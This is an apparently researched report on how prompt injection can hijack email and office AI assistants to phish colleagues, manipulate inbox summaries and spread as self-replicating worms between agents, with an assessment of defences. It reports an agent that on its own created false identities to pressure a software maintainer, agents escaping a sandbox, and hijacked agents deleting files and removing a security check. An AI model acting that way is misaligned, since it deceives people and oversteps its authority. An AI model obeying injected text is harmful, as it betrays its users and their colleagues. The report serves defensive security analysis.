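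An attacker who keeps trying also risks exposure, because every failed attempt leaves an email that a filter or a suspicious employee might notice. The developer can train the next model against any attack that becomes known. The simple calculation also probably overstates the risk by treating the skilled, tailored attacks in a benchmark as typical of what arrives in Alice's inbox.

A single successful hijack can still reach many people. In CAISI's phishing task, the hijacked agent had to write to everyone its user was due to meet that day. Injections that copy themselves could reach more people, because each message might hijack the recipient's assistant.

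### When an ordinary request is enough

Attackers don't always need a prompt injection in the technical sense. The security company Varonis set up an agent on OpenClaw, a platform for running AI agents, and gave it a mailbox of invented but realistic business data. Varonis then sent it ordinary phishing emails with plausible requests to test whether it would check who was asking before it acted. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) calls this "agent phishing".

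Varonis tested an AI agent in four scenarios, under generic and strict instructions, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the first scenario, someone posed as the team leader from an outside Gmail address and asked for access to an internal system. The agent searched the mailbox, found passwords and access keys, and sent them to the outsider. In the second, it sent an outsider a file on 247 business customers. It failed both tests under both sets of instructions, even though the strict set told it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

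The agent did better when the deception was technical. In a gift card scam, the agent with the generic instructions opened the fake site and filled in made-up details before it recognised the page as phishing. With the strict instructions, it blocked the scam immediately. In the fourth scenario, a malicious app requested access to the agent's Google account. The agent visited the suspicious site to inspect the request, but refused it under both sets of instructions.

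Varonis sells security products, and it reports results by scenario without saying how many runs each result is based on. Four scenarios with one simulated mailbox can't give a reliable rate, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. Varonis didn't test whether the agent would write to colleagues on an outsider's behalf, but it warns that a compromised agent could, and it recommends human approval before an agent writes to anyone for the first time.

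Even so, the results make the good news from the injection benchmarks less reassuring, because an assistant that ignores planted commands could still do what a stranger asks if the request resembles normal work. Training a model to ignore every request in an email would make it much less useful, since answering requests from people who write to Alice is a large part of an email assistant's job.

### Injections in real phishing emails

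Criminals have begun to write malicious emails for AI assistants as well as for people. In July 2025, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported attacks that hid malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. In October 2026, the company described a campaign in which each email targeted both the recipient and the recipient's assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The emails carried a password-protected attachment that led to stolen credentials or malware, along with hidden text that could make the assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent when it summarised the inbox.

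Another of Barracuda's real-world examples was an invoice email containing hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority item to its summary. The item changed a supplier's payment details so that the employee might send the money to the attacker. Bargury had demonstrated a simpler version in 2024, in which an outsider emailed an employee false bank details for a trusted business. When the employee later asked Copilot for the business's bank details, Copilot could find the email and present the attacker's account as the right one.

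In both payment schemes, the assistant misleads its own user. It doesn't have to send anything, so requiring Alice to approve outgoing email would not help. The attacker needs only one employee to believe the summary, and that employee may trust it more than an email from a stranger. An outsider who wanted Bob to redirect a payment might therefore do better to email Bob and mislead his assistant than to go through Alice.

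Barracuda did not say how widespread the October campaign was, or how often the hidden text had any effect. Its finding shows that attackers are trying this, but not that it works. Mascellino also reports that injected text could contain instructions for an assistant to make a wire transfer or leak data, but Barracuda did not see this succeed.

### The record of real incidents

None of Barracuda's examples, as Mascellino reports them, is a confirmed case of a hijacked assistant writing to its user's colleagues. The evidence for that step comes from simulations such as CAISI's. Real attackers put injections in emails, hijacked agents send phishing emails in tests, and Ho and colleagues found that people fall for messages from a colleague's account. These separate findings don't establish that the whole attack has happened.

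Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, sorts evidence into levels that separate laboratory demonstrations from confirmed incidents. He argues that a plausible combination of demonstrated parts "must not be presented as an observed campaign". He studies a more elaborate attack than the one on Alice and Bob, in which someone plants dormant instructions in many agents and a later message activates them. He found no public record of that complete attack in the evidence he had reviewed up to 5 August 2026. This doesn't settle whether the simpler attack has ever happened.

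His review is more informative about assistants whose memory or saved instructions someone has altered. Experimenters have planted harmful conditions in agents' memory, in the documents they retrieve and in their add-ons, often with high success rates. The damage depends on what the surrounding software allows, since an agent that can only draft text cannot send it. These experiments show that an alteration can work, but they don't measure how often it leads to phishing of colleagues. An ordinary hijacking test could also miss an alteration that stays inactive until a particular message arrives.

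A shortage of confirmed cases would be only weak evidence that the attack is rare. If Alice's assistant sent Bob a phishing email through her account, investigators would see the right address and no suspicious login. They might reasonably conclude that Alice had sent it herself, or that a criminal had stolen her session without leaving a trace. To identify the cause, they would need a record of what the assistant had read before it wrote to Bob, and they would have to think to check it.

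In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed a real incident that looks similar but had a different cause. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. It created false online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the code and refused to approve it. The institute says the agent did this "without specific prompting" (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

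Nobody had hijacked this agent. It turned to deception while pursuing the goal of its test, so it illustrates a separate problem, that of an assistant deceiving people for its own purposes. It also wrote to a stranger under invented names, whereas a hijacked assistant would write to Bob with Alice's real identity. Filtering injections out of Alice's email would not prevent behaviour like this, but limiting what an agent can send without approval might help with both problems.

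## Why would a colleague act on the message?

If an outsider hijacks Alice's assistant and uses it to message Bob, Bob might believe the message because he knows the sender, because it fits what he and Alice are working on, or because he asks whether it is genuine and gets a reassuring answer. Researchers have measured how people respond to internal senders and to accurate context, though never in quite this situation. The effect of a reassuring answer is still almost entirely inferred.

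### A familiar sender

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment, which tested how 9,129 employees of a large American public university responded to simulated phishing emails. The emails seemed to come from inside the university and bypassed its filters. Each employee received one of six emails, three written by a communications professional and three by OpenAI's GPT-4 from the same prompts. The researchers lightly edited the professional's versions so that each matched its GPT-4 counterpart in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. Every email asked the recipient to follow a link and enter information.

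| Apparent sender and topic | Clicked, human-written | Clicked, GPT-4 | Entered data, human-written | Entered data, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's supervisor, professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| University address, an upcoming event | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Unknown colleague, a job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

GPT-4 did about as well as the professional. It got significantly more clicks and data than the professional only with the event email. Each writer had only one email per scenario, so that difference may reflect the particular email more than the writer.

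The scenario mattered much more. About 11% of the people who heard from their supervisor entered data, ten times the share among those who heard from a colleague they didn't know. People were more likely to open the supervisor's email, but that explains little of the gap, because the shares among those who opened the email were still about 18% and 2%. The emails also differed in topic, and a job offer from a stranger is odder than a request from one's boss about professional development, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the sender alone. A supervisor also has authority over Bob that Alice may lack.

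One in nine is far above the conversion rates from the real attacks of 2018, but those rates included only accounts that went on to send phishing emails themselves. The simulated emails were also certain to get past the filters, and some recipients said they trusted the link because it pointed to a domain affiliated with the university. A real attacker often wouldn't have such a link.

Bethany and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 4.77 for the statement that the internal address had influenced their trust, 4.35 for one about the email's relevance, and only 3.43 for one about urgency, which awareness campaigns often stress. The respondents were a small, self-selected group explaining their behaviour after the fact, and the researchers didn't put the same questions to people who had ignored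 the email. But the answers suggest that people who know about phishing may still treat an internal address as proof of safety.

More than a third of the employees held student jobs, and they were the most likely to enter data, at 6.8%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to an ordinary company. Still, 11 of the 202 employees in finance, Bob's profession, entered data. That is 5.4%, slightly above the 5.1% for the whole university. In IT and information security, 10 of 201 did, about the same rate as everyone else. These groups are too small for fine comparisons, but the results give no sign that working in finance or security offers much protection.

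### Accurate context

GPT-4's emails in that experiment were templates. An assistant with access to Alice's mailbox could draw on what she and Bob had discussed. For some of the university's employees, the email matched a real conversation by chance, because they had talked about professional development with their supervisor on the day it arrived.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested phishing emails tailored to each recipient. Their tool searched the web for information about each person, then had a language model write and send the email. Of the recipients, 54% clicked the link. The click rate was also 54% for an email by human experts, 56% for AI emails that a person had checked, and 12% for a lightly adapted spam email.

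These percentages come from only 101 people in four groups of about 25, so a measured 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. The participants had signed up through university flyers and mailing lists, and the researchers had told them to expect targeted marketing, so they were probably more willing to click than an employee at work. The experiment is better evidence that software could match a competent human writer than that half of any workforce would click. About 40% of those in the AI groups who explained their reaction said personalisation had increased their trust. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the researchers had to use an outside domain, and a message from Alice's real account would remove that reason.

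The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same 101 participants, so it is not a replication. The closest study to a replication is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), in which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues targeted 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. These emails also came from outside the organisation and drew on public web pages. AI-personalised emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, against about 4% for generic ones. When a senior researcher spent seven minutes on each email, 24.2% of recipients clicked, but only 99 people received one of these emails.

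Several differences could explain the fall from 54% to 10%. The university had told its staff about a week earlier to expect phishing training, which it ran regularly. Czybik and colleagues also used smaller models that ran on their own hardware. They regard their figure as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, which seems right for similar universities.

Personalisation may have helped somewhat less than the headline comparison suggests. Only people with information online could receive a personalised email, and small control groups of such people clicked on generic emails 3.3% to 7.6% of the time, often above the 4% average. Longer profiles didn't always help either, since the third of recipients with the longest ones clicked least, at about 6%, compared with about 12% for the other two thirds. Given more material, the models paraphrased more and kept less closely to the facts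 that would have made the email personal. A hijacked assistant would have far better material than a web search provides, but could use it poorly in the same way.

Nobody has yet measured the effect of private mailbox context on unsuspecting employees, because that would mean sending highly personal deceptions into real workplaces. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with a survey that asked 180 American workers for details of their jobs, a coworker's name and a shared project. OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned these into simulated phishing emails. Workers chose to open the link in 31.9% of responses when the email mentioned only the workplace, and in 43.0% when the model also had the person's role, coworker and project.

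The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so these percentages don't predict how many people would click at work. The increase is more informative, and the participants' comments help explain it. Accurate details about their work made an email convincing, while wrong or vague ones made it less so. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 gave it as a reason for doubt, for instance because such a request would normally come by phone or in Teams. An assistant that works in Alice's usual channels and reads her real correspondence should make fewer of these mistakes. But none of the survey's emails appeared to come from the coworker, so even this study doesn't cover Alice writing to Bob about their own project.

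### "Is this really you?"

When survey participants chose not to open the link, about half the time they chose to investigate. Francia and colleagues didn't ask how they would investigate, but Bob's method could decide whether the phishing works. If he phones Alice or walks over to her desk, he will learn that she didn't send the email. If he replies to it, the hijacked assistant can read his question and answer from her mailbox. Asking on Teams may not help either, because the assistant may also handle her chats.

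Real attackers have answered such questions, both in 2018 and in Microsoft's energy-company case, but neither source shows how many recipients then did as they were asked. The experiments don't show this either. Bethany and colleagues used a platform that recorded replies but published no results on those replies, and the German study measured clicks on a single email.

A reassuring reply from the right address would probably persuade many people, because the university employees relied heavily on that address. Replying could also backfire, since each exchange gives Alice another chance to notice a conversation she didn't take part in. No one has tested how many more people a two-way conversation would deceive, so any figure would be a guess.

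### What training changes

Employers usually respond to phishing by training staff to spot it. The best evidence on how well this works comes from an eight-month randomised trial with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of training with none. Employees in the training groups saw training material whenever they clicked on a simulated phishing link, while the control group saw only an error page.

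Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email made a far bigger difference. The least effective email got 1.8% of recipients to click, while the most effective, about vacation policy, got 30.8%. Over eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, up from fewer than 10% in the first month. The separate annual security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it long before.

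By a rough calculation, a 1.7-point drop in the click rate would do little against a hijacked assistant. If each colleague independently has a 10% chance of clicking, which was typical of the trial, an attacker needs to reach seven people for a better than even chance of at least one click. Cutting the rate to 8.3% raises that number to eight. A click alone doesn't give away a password, but the same comparison applies to any step where the attacker needs only one person to make a mistake.

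Part of the problem is that few employees read the material. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later, but people who finish optional training may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain the difference, because people who completed the static version showed no such benefit. Better training may therefore help, if employers can get people to do it.

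Training may help even less against emails from a colleague's hijacked account, which the trial didn't include. At the American university, only one questionnaire respondent admitted to entering data without checking the email first. The others had commonly checked the sender's address and the wording, both of which would look right in a message from Alice's assistant. Bethany and colleagues recommend teaching people that someone else may control a real internal account, but they didn't test whether this works. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the German study, advises organisations to assume in their planning that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

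### Would an "AI-written" label help?

Bob might be more careful if he knew that software had written the message. Research on labels that identify text as AI-written mostly concerns news, social media and advice. It suggests that a label can lower readers' opinion of the writer without much changing what readers believe or do.

According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Disclosure affects persuasion much less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages were nearly as persuasive with an AI label as without one. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain notice that an adviser was an AI did not measurably change how people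 saw it. Explicit warnings about its tendency to flatter reduced trust slightly and had limited effect on how far people followed its advice.

When only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, even after someone has explained the labelling policy to them, according to earlier research described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). If a company labelled its assistants' emails, colleagues might be more likely to trust an unlabelled email that a criminal had typed from Alice's stolen account.

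None of these experiments involved a request from a colleague, so they are indirect evidence about Bob. Also, in an office where assistants write much of the routine email, the label would appear on both honest and hijacked messages, and Bob would soon learn to ignore it. A warning that a particular email looks suspicious would give him more information. Bethany and colleagues cite a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of more than 14,000 people at a company, in which such warnings reduced susceptibility to phishing.

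### When Bob reads only a summary

Bob may never read the message itself. He may see only his assistant's summary, which criminals have already tried to manipulate.

*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, shows that text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot add an attacker's content to an otherwise normal summary. The addition could look like a security alert from Microsoft, with a link. In some cases Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put information from them into the link, so a click could have sent that information to the attacker.

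The results depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button sometimes detected the attempt and refused, and the Copilot pane beside the inbox was usually cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to include the attacker's text. Permiso gives no success rates, so this ranking is rough. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour in January and finished rolling out a fix on 11 March, before Permiso published, so this specific weakness should be gone. However, Permiso notes that another group had reported a similar result with Google's Gemini.

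Permiso argues that people trust an assistant's summary more than the email behind it. One of its researchers said the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant's interface (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). Permiso didn't test this on users, so it is only the researcher's impression, but it is plausible because a summary can leave out the odd phrasing or unexpected format that made the survey's participants suspicious.

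Microsoft has since added a check on inbound email. Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* reports that one version of Microsoft Defender can detect injected instructions before an assistant reads them. The check doesn't cover every file or Teams message that Copilot might summarise, so a manipulated summary could still reach Bob.

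## Can the attack pass from one assistant to the next?

An injection that changes what Bob's assistant tells him may also change what it writes to other people. The email that hijacked Alice's assistant could then hijack Bob's, and after that the assistant of anyone Bob writes to. The outsider needs a self-replicating injection to do this, a prompt injection that makes the assistant copy the injection into what it sends or writes. Security researchers often call this attack a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. A self-replicating injection is only text that a model follows, whereas those programs usually exploit a software flaw.

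The attack spreads if the next assistant reads the message, follows the injected instructions (including the one to copy them), and can write somewhere that other assistants will read, such as an email, a shared file or a group chat. Much of this depends on how the office has set up its assistants. Microsoft's Cowork can start a task when an email arrives, so Bob's assistant might read and answer the message within minutes. If Bob has to ask for help with each email, the injection has no effect until he asks about that one. If he also checks every draft before it goes out, he may notice text that doesn't belong there.

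A self-replicating injection exploits the model, so it can spread without fooling anyone. The 2018 attacks depended on people giving up their passwords, so their conversion rates are a poor guide to how such an injection would spread.

### A worm for email assistants

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built the first well-known attack of this kind and called it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They simulated email assistants using the mail of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal email became public. Before drafting a reply, each assistant searched its mailbox for related messages and gave them to the model as background, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An email with an injection could therefore stay in the mailbox unused until a search retrieved it. The assistant would then copy the injection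 into its reply, along with confidential details from other emails, and the reply would arrive in the next mailbox.

The injection worked only when an assistant's search retrieved it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as a single hop that ends once the search stops returning the infected email. That may understate what Morris II showed, since the revised version of the study also examined the attack over several hops. *AgentWorm* also criticises the study for using simplified assistants and relying on strong assumptions about how they worked, which seems fair. An assistant that retrieved different emails, or waited for its user to press "send", could have stopped the attack from spreading.

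A self-replicating injection has to reappear in what the assistant writes, and Cohen and colleagues used this to detect it. Their detector compares the assistant's input with its output and raises an alarm when the two are too similar. In their tests it caught every worm message and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, a company whose assistants write 10,000 messages a day would get about 150 false alarms. The rate could be higher in a real office, because people also quote and forward earlier messages for legitimate reasons.

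### Agents that share a task

Many companies use several agents on one job, with only the first reading material from outside. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether an attack could still reach the others. One agent in their chain read an email, a PDF or a web page, and others, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer, worked on what it passed along. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

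Lee and Tiwari compared a self-replicating injection with a plain one that could pass an instruction only to the next agent. When every agent saw the whole conversation, the self-replicating version was better at spreading scams, malicious links and false content. Its success rate was about 14% higher with GPT-4o and about three times as high with GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the conversation, the self-replicating version did about 20% worse than when agents saw everything, because a single agent that failed to copy it ended the chain. But the plain version struggled to get past two agents. An office is closer to this second arrangement, because Bob's assistant sees only what Alice's assistant sends it.

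Stealing data was a more complicated attack, because one agent had to find the data and another had to write the code that sent it out. With more than three agents, the plain injection did slightly better at this than the one that copied itself, probably because having to reproduce the injection at every step gave the agents another chance to make a mistake.

GPT-3.5 was more resistant than GPT-4o, even though it was the weaker model. When self-replicating attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the injected text in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 more often tried to comply but made mistakes, such as copying the injection incompletely. Such mistakes now offer little protection, because current models follow long instructions far more accurately. Whether an attack spreads among current models depends mainly on whether they recognise it, and the best of them are also much better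 at that.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. They started the infection by overriding one agent's instructions directly, so this part of the study didn't test how an outsider would get in. When the injection could influence how important the agents' memory system judged it to be, it reached all ten agents in the smallest town in about five turns and all 50 in the largest in about 11. Otherwise the agents stopped recalling it and the infection died out within a few turns. Morris II had the same weakness, because it could spread only if the system retrieved the injection.

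As a defence, Lee and Tiwari tagged each agent's output so that the next agent could distinguish it from a user's request. Neither the tag nor existing defences stopped the spread alone, but combinations of the two worked well. It makes sense that the tag wasn't enough by itself, because it only marks where the text came from, and the model still has to treat that text with suspicion. The tag would also look the same after an agent was hijacked, as would a label on AI-written email.

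### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested the spread on OpenClaw, a real agent platform that had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Varonis had tried ordinary phishing emails on the same platform. An OpenClaw agent keeps its standing instructions in text files, which it loads at the start of every session and can edit. The attack gets the agent to save the injection in these files. In the earlier classification, this is an assistant with altered instructions.

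The experimenters compromised one agent themselves and measured whether it could compromise a second. The first agent could send the second a link to a web page, recommend an add-on from the platform's public marketplace, or put the injected instructions directly in a chat message. It had up to three attempts, each with up to eight conversation turns, and no human intervened. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the injected instructions, carried out the attacker's task after a restart, and then repeated the instructions in reply to a routine request.

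Over 2,250 trials, the attack success rate was 63%. It varied a good deal between models, and persistence paid off against most of them:

| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

The first-attempt figures average about 46%. That is probably the better guide for email, because a hijacked assistant that kept arguing with a colleague's assistant would leave a long, conspicuous thread.

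The add-on was the most effective route, with 82% success, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Even Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, accepted the add-on in about half the trials. Agents seem to trust something they install more than something a stranger tells them, although the marketplace only scanned add-ons for malware and did not require a review. This route matters less for a company that decides centrally what its assistants may install.

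In the main trials, "propagation" meant that the second agent repeated the injection, and nobody checked whether a third agent obeyed it. Zhang and colleagues tested that separately with 90 chains of up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when they relied on the add-on, 4.1 when they used a web page and 3.0 when they used direct messages. Each model that passed on a direct message reworded it a little, so over several hops the request became vaguer and less authoritative. A link or a file stays the same however many agents share it. An injection in the text of emails between assistants may therefore weaken as it spreads, while one in a shared document may not.

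Agents never cleaned themselves up. In a further 90 trials, the saved injection was still there after five restarts every time.

Several features of the test probably make these rates too high for a typical workplace. The agents had OpenClaw's default permissions, which let them run commands and edit their own instructions without asking anyone. No people were using the chat channels, so nobody could question the attack or make it less prominent by posting other messages. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to spread more slowly and succeed less often in real use. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.2, did well in CAISI's July test, although that test didn't involve add-ons or persuasion over several turns.

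Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform, shares OpenClaw's weakness. It scans add-ons for dangerous commands and loads them only when needed. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, the add-on route succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% on OpenClaw using the same model. The scanner blocked the original add-ons every time but missed the adapted ones. It hindered the attack but didn't remove the underlying problem, which is that both platforms let a model decide whether text from a stranger should become part of its own instructions.

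Zhang and colleagues also project an outbreak across 40,000 agents, but the projection depends on how many others each agent contacts, which they assumed rather than measured.

### Which defences stopped it

Operators of OpenClaw can restrict which commands an agent may run, or turn on a sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a sealed-off environment and discards file changes when the session ends. Zhang and colleagues tried both with four of the five models.

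| Stage of the attack | No added control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saves the injection | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent carries out the attacker's task | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent repeats the injection | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped every full attack in the test, because each attacker's task needed a command that the restriction blocked. But the agents still saved the injection and passed it to others at nearly the usual rate, which the researchers compare to carrying a disease without symptoms. This control would not stop phishing, since an assistant can write to a colleague without running a command.

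The sandbox broke the cycle because the agent's edits to its own instructions never reached the real files. This protection doesn't depend on the model's good judgement, so it should hold for other models as long as the sandbox does. But sandboxes can fail, and Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their sandbox in July through a previously unknown flaw in other software.

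This test also differs from the example of Alice and Bob. AgentWorm needs a saved copy, which the agent then repeats in later conversations. An email assistant could put an injection straight into its reply without saving anything, and discarding file changes afterwards would not recall the email.

Telling the agent to be careful helped only somewhat. Zhang and colleagues took the warnings from security advice published by OpenClaw users. General caution about links and outside messages cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and adding a rule that outside content is data, not instructions, cut it to 53%. It fell to 37% when the agent was also explicitly told not to change its own instruction files at outsiders' request. When this failed, the agent had usually read the warning and the injection in the same file, given them equal weight, and followed whichever gave more concrete instructions.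 An attack that still works more than a third of the time could easily keep spreading if each agent talks to several others.

In April 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and found that hardly any of the 82 they could analyse turned on the controls that worked. None enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required authentication from anyone connecting to the agent, so their owners had evidently thought about security, but authentication doesn't stop a hostile message that arrives through a permitted channel.

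The published files aren't a random sample. Many were templates or backups, only 14 came from active deployments, and companies with a security team probably don't post their settings publicly. Even so, zero out of 82 is striking. Inconvenience may explain part of it. One operator complained that OpenClaw's approval prompts took 20 to 30 minutes a day and went back to an older version. Zhang and colleagues recommend shipping the software with the sandbox already on, so that running without it would at least be a deliberate choice.

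### Spread between different products

Giving departments different assistants might spare Alice's company some of this risk, but Zha and Wang found that variety alone may not help. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), they reported tests on three open-source agent platforms, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. An injection that began with one message from an account with no special access passed through three agents on each platform. The same injection, without modification, also passed through three agents on a mixture of platforms that shared a chat channel.

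These agents wake at intervals and check their notes for unfinished work. Once an injection was in the notes, the next check set it off without anyone opening a message or asking for anything. The time between checks therefore largely determined how fast the attack spread. Zha and Wang suggest that with short intervals an injection could reach every connected agent within minutes, although their longest chain had three agents.

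In one test, an agent that could only read and write files and send messages passed the injection to an agent that could run commands, which then did what the attacker wanted. This may be the most worrying result for a company. It suggests that limiting Alice's assistant protects little if it can write to a more powerful one in finance or IT, which treats the message as ordinary business from a colleague.

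Zha and Wang tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both complied 100% of the time. These rates are harder to interpret because the results don't include the number of trials, and both are small models that their developers have long since replaced. The experiment is better evidence about how the platforms handle text than about how a current model would respond.

Zha and Wang also looked at whether summarising would weaken an injection, as rewording did in AgentWorm. They used an automated process to produce injections that kept more of their effect after a model had summarised or paraphrased them. They published only the general trend, without examples. If the trend holds, companies shouldn't count on injections weakening as they pass from one assistant to the next.

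The researchers also switched off permissions one at a time on one platform. Without permission to send messages, the agent still saved the injection but could not pass it on, while an agent without permission to write files could pass it on without saving it. This supports the doubt about relying on a sandbox for email, since an assistant can spread an injection it has never stored. Removing both permissions stopped the attack completely but also made the agent much less useful.

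Their own defence tries to avoid that trade-off by controlling the order of events. They warn of a sequence in which an agent writes untrusted text to a file, later loads that file into the model, and then does something risky, such as sending a message. Each step is normal by itself. The defence labels untrusted text and refuses to load a file containing it while the agent can still take risky actions. It also locks the agent's main instructions and allows only fixed kinds of entry into long-term memory. When the agent has to read something from outside, such as a new email, it cannot take risky actions until a check outside the model clears it.

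Zha and Wang tried this on only one platform, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They say the agents could still do their normal work. They also prove that no injection can complete the dangerous sequence if the system intercepts every relevant read, labels all text derived from an untrusted source, and enforces the limits on risky actions. The proof is useful because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Real software could still violate the assumptions, for instance if an add-on reads a file without the check.

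The defence would probably delay email the most, because its rules count sending a message as a risky action. If it were applied strictly, Alice's assistant would have to wait for clearance before nearly every reply to an outsider. Zha and Wang have not yet published how much delay the system adds, and their test doesn't show how much ordinary correspondence it would hold up. A company might accept the delay for messages with links or payment details and relax the rule for other messages, but it would then lose the guarantee.

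### OpenAI's examples

OpenAI found that its own models could also copy injections. *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, its post of 25 September 2026, describes examples from simulated email, file and Slack tasks. The examples came from work with GPT-Red, an automated system for finding attacks that OpenAI had been using to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection. OpenAI says its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's attacks.

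According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI rewarded the attacking model for injections that both achieved a harmful goal and got the target to repeat the injection where others could read it. The training focused on tasks involving connected services such as email and calendars, so it is especially relevant to office assistants.

In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email and arrange a training session. The email contained an instruction to quote the whole message in the reply. The assistant did so, and its reply carried the injection to the recipient. Unlike AgentWorm, this attack did not alter settings or run commands. It used only the permissions any assistant needs to answer email. The result would have looked much like an ordinary reply with the earlier message underneath, so a user who glanced at the draft might well have approved it.

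The other examples did more damage. In a file task, a false system warning led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then write the injection into a file. In another, the agent removed a security check from a software build script. In the Slack example, harmless-looking messages led the agent from one to the next until it was working for the attacker instead of the user. The agent finally sent messages and reposted the injection. A filter that examines one message at a time could have trouble detecting this attack, because no single message contains all of it.

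The target in the email and file cases was an internal research version of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The Slack case is better evidence about capable assistants, since its target was GPT-5.5. OpenAI has trained later models against GPT-Red, so the same injections would probably work less well on them. The cases are also individual examples, so they show that the models could copy an injection but not how often they would.

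As Cross points out, the published examples show only one agent reproducing the injection. They don't show that the recipient's assistant obeyed the copy. The experiments on OpenClaw and the three unnamed platforms included that step, but with weaker models and broader permissions. No single study combines a recent leading model, ordinary email permissions and a chain of several assistants, the combination that matters most for Alice and Bob.

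OpenAI's main response is to make self-replication one of the goals GPT-Red pursues in training, so that future models will have been trained on such injections before release. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, adds that the company runs its experiments with attacking models in its most heavily protected research clusters. The training should help against familiar kinds of attack, but it can't give the sort of guarantee Zha and Wang aim for, because the model still has to detect each injection, and a small failure rate matters more when every failure produces further attempts.

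### Outside the laboratory

OpenAI said it had no sign that self-replicating injections had been part of a real security incident or had appeared outside its training and testing environments. The other studies also used only isolated networks and accounts that the researchers controlled.

Some AI agents in everyday use have obeyed text from strangers, which is the weakness such an attack would start from. Cross reports that the security company Zenity disclosed three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, on 24 September 2026. An outsider could hijack the agent and steal customer records by entering text in a sales enquiry form, without any employee clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by 19 August. Antipov describes a check of 11 popular AI agents in which harmful instructions in a software project's files could push 10 of them towards running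 a dangerous command in at least some of the scenarios. Neither case involved an attack copying itself to another agent, but an agent that obeys text from strangers and can also write to others meets most of the conditions for spread.

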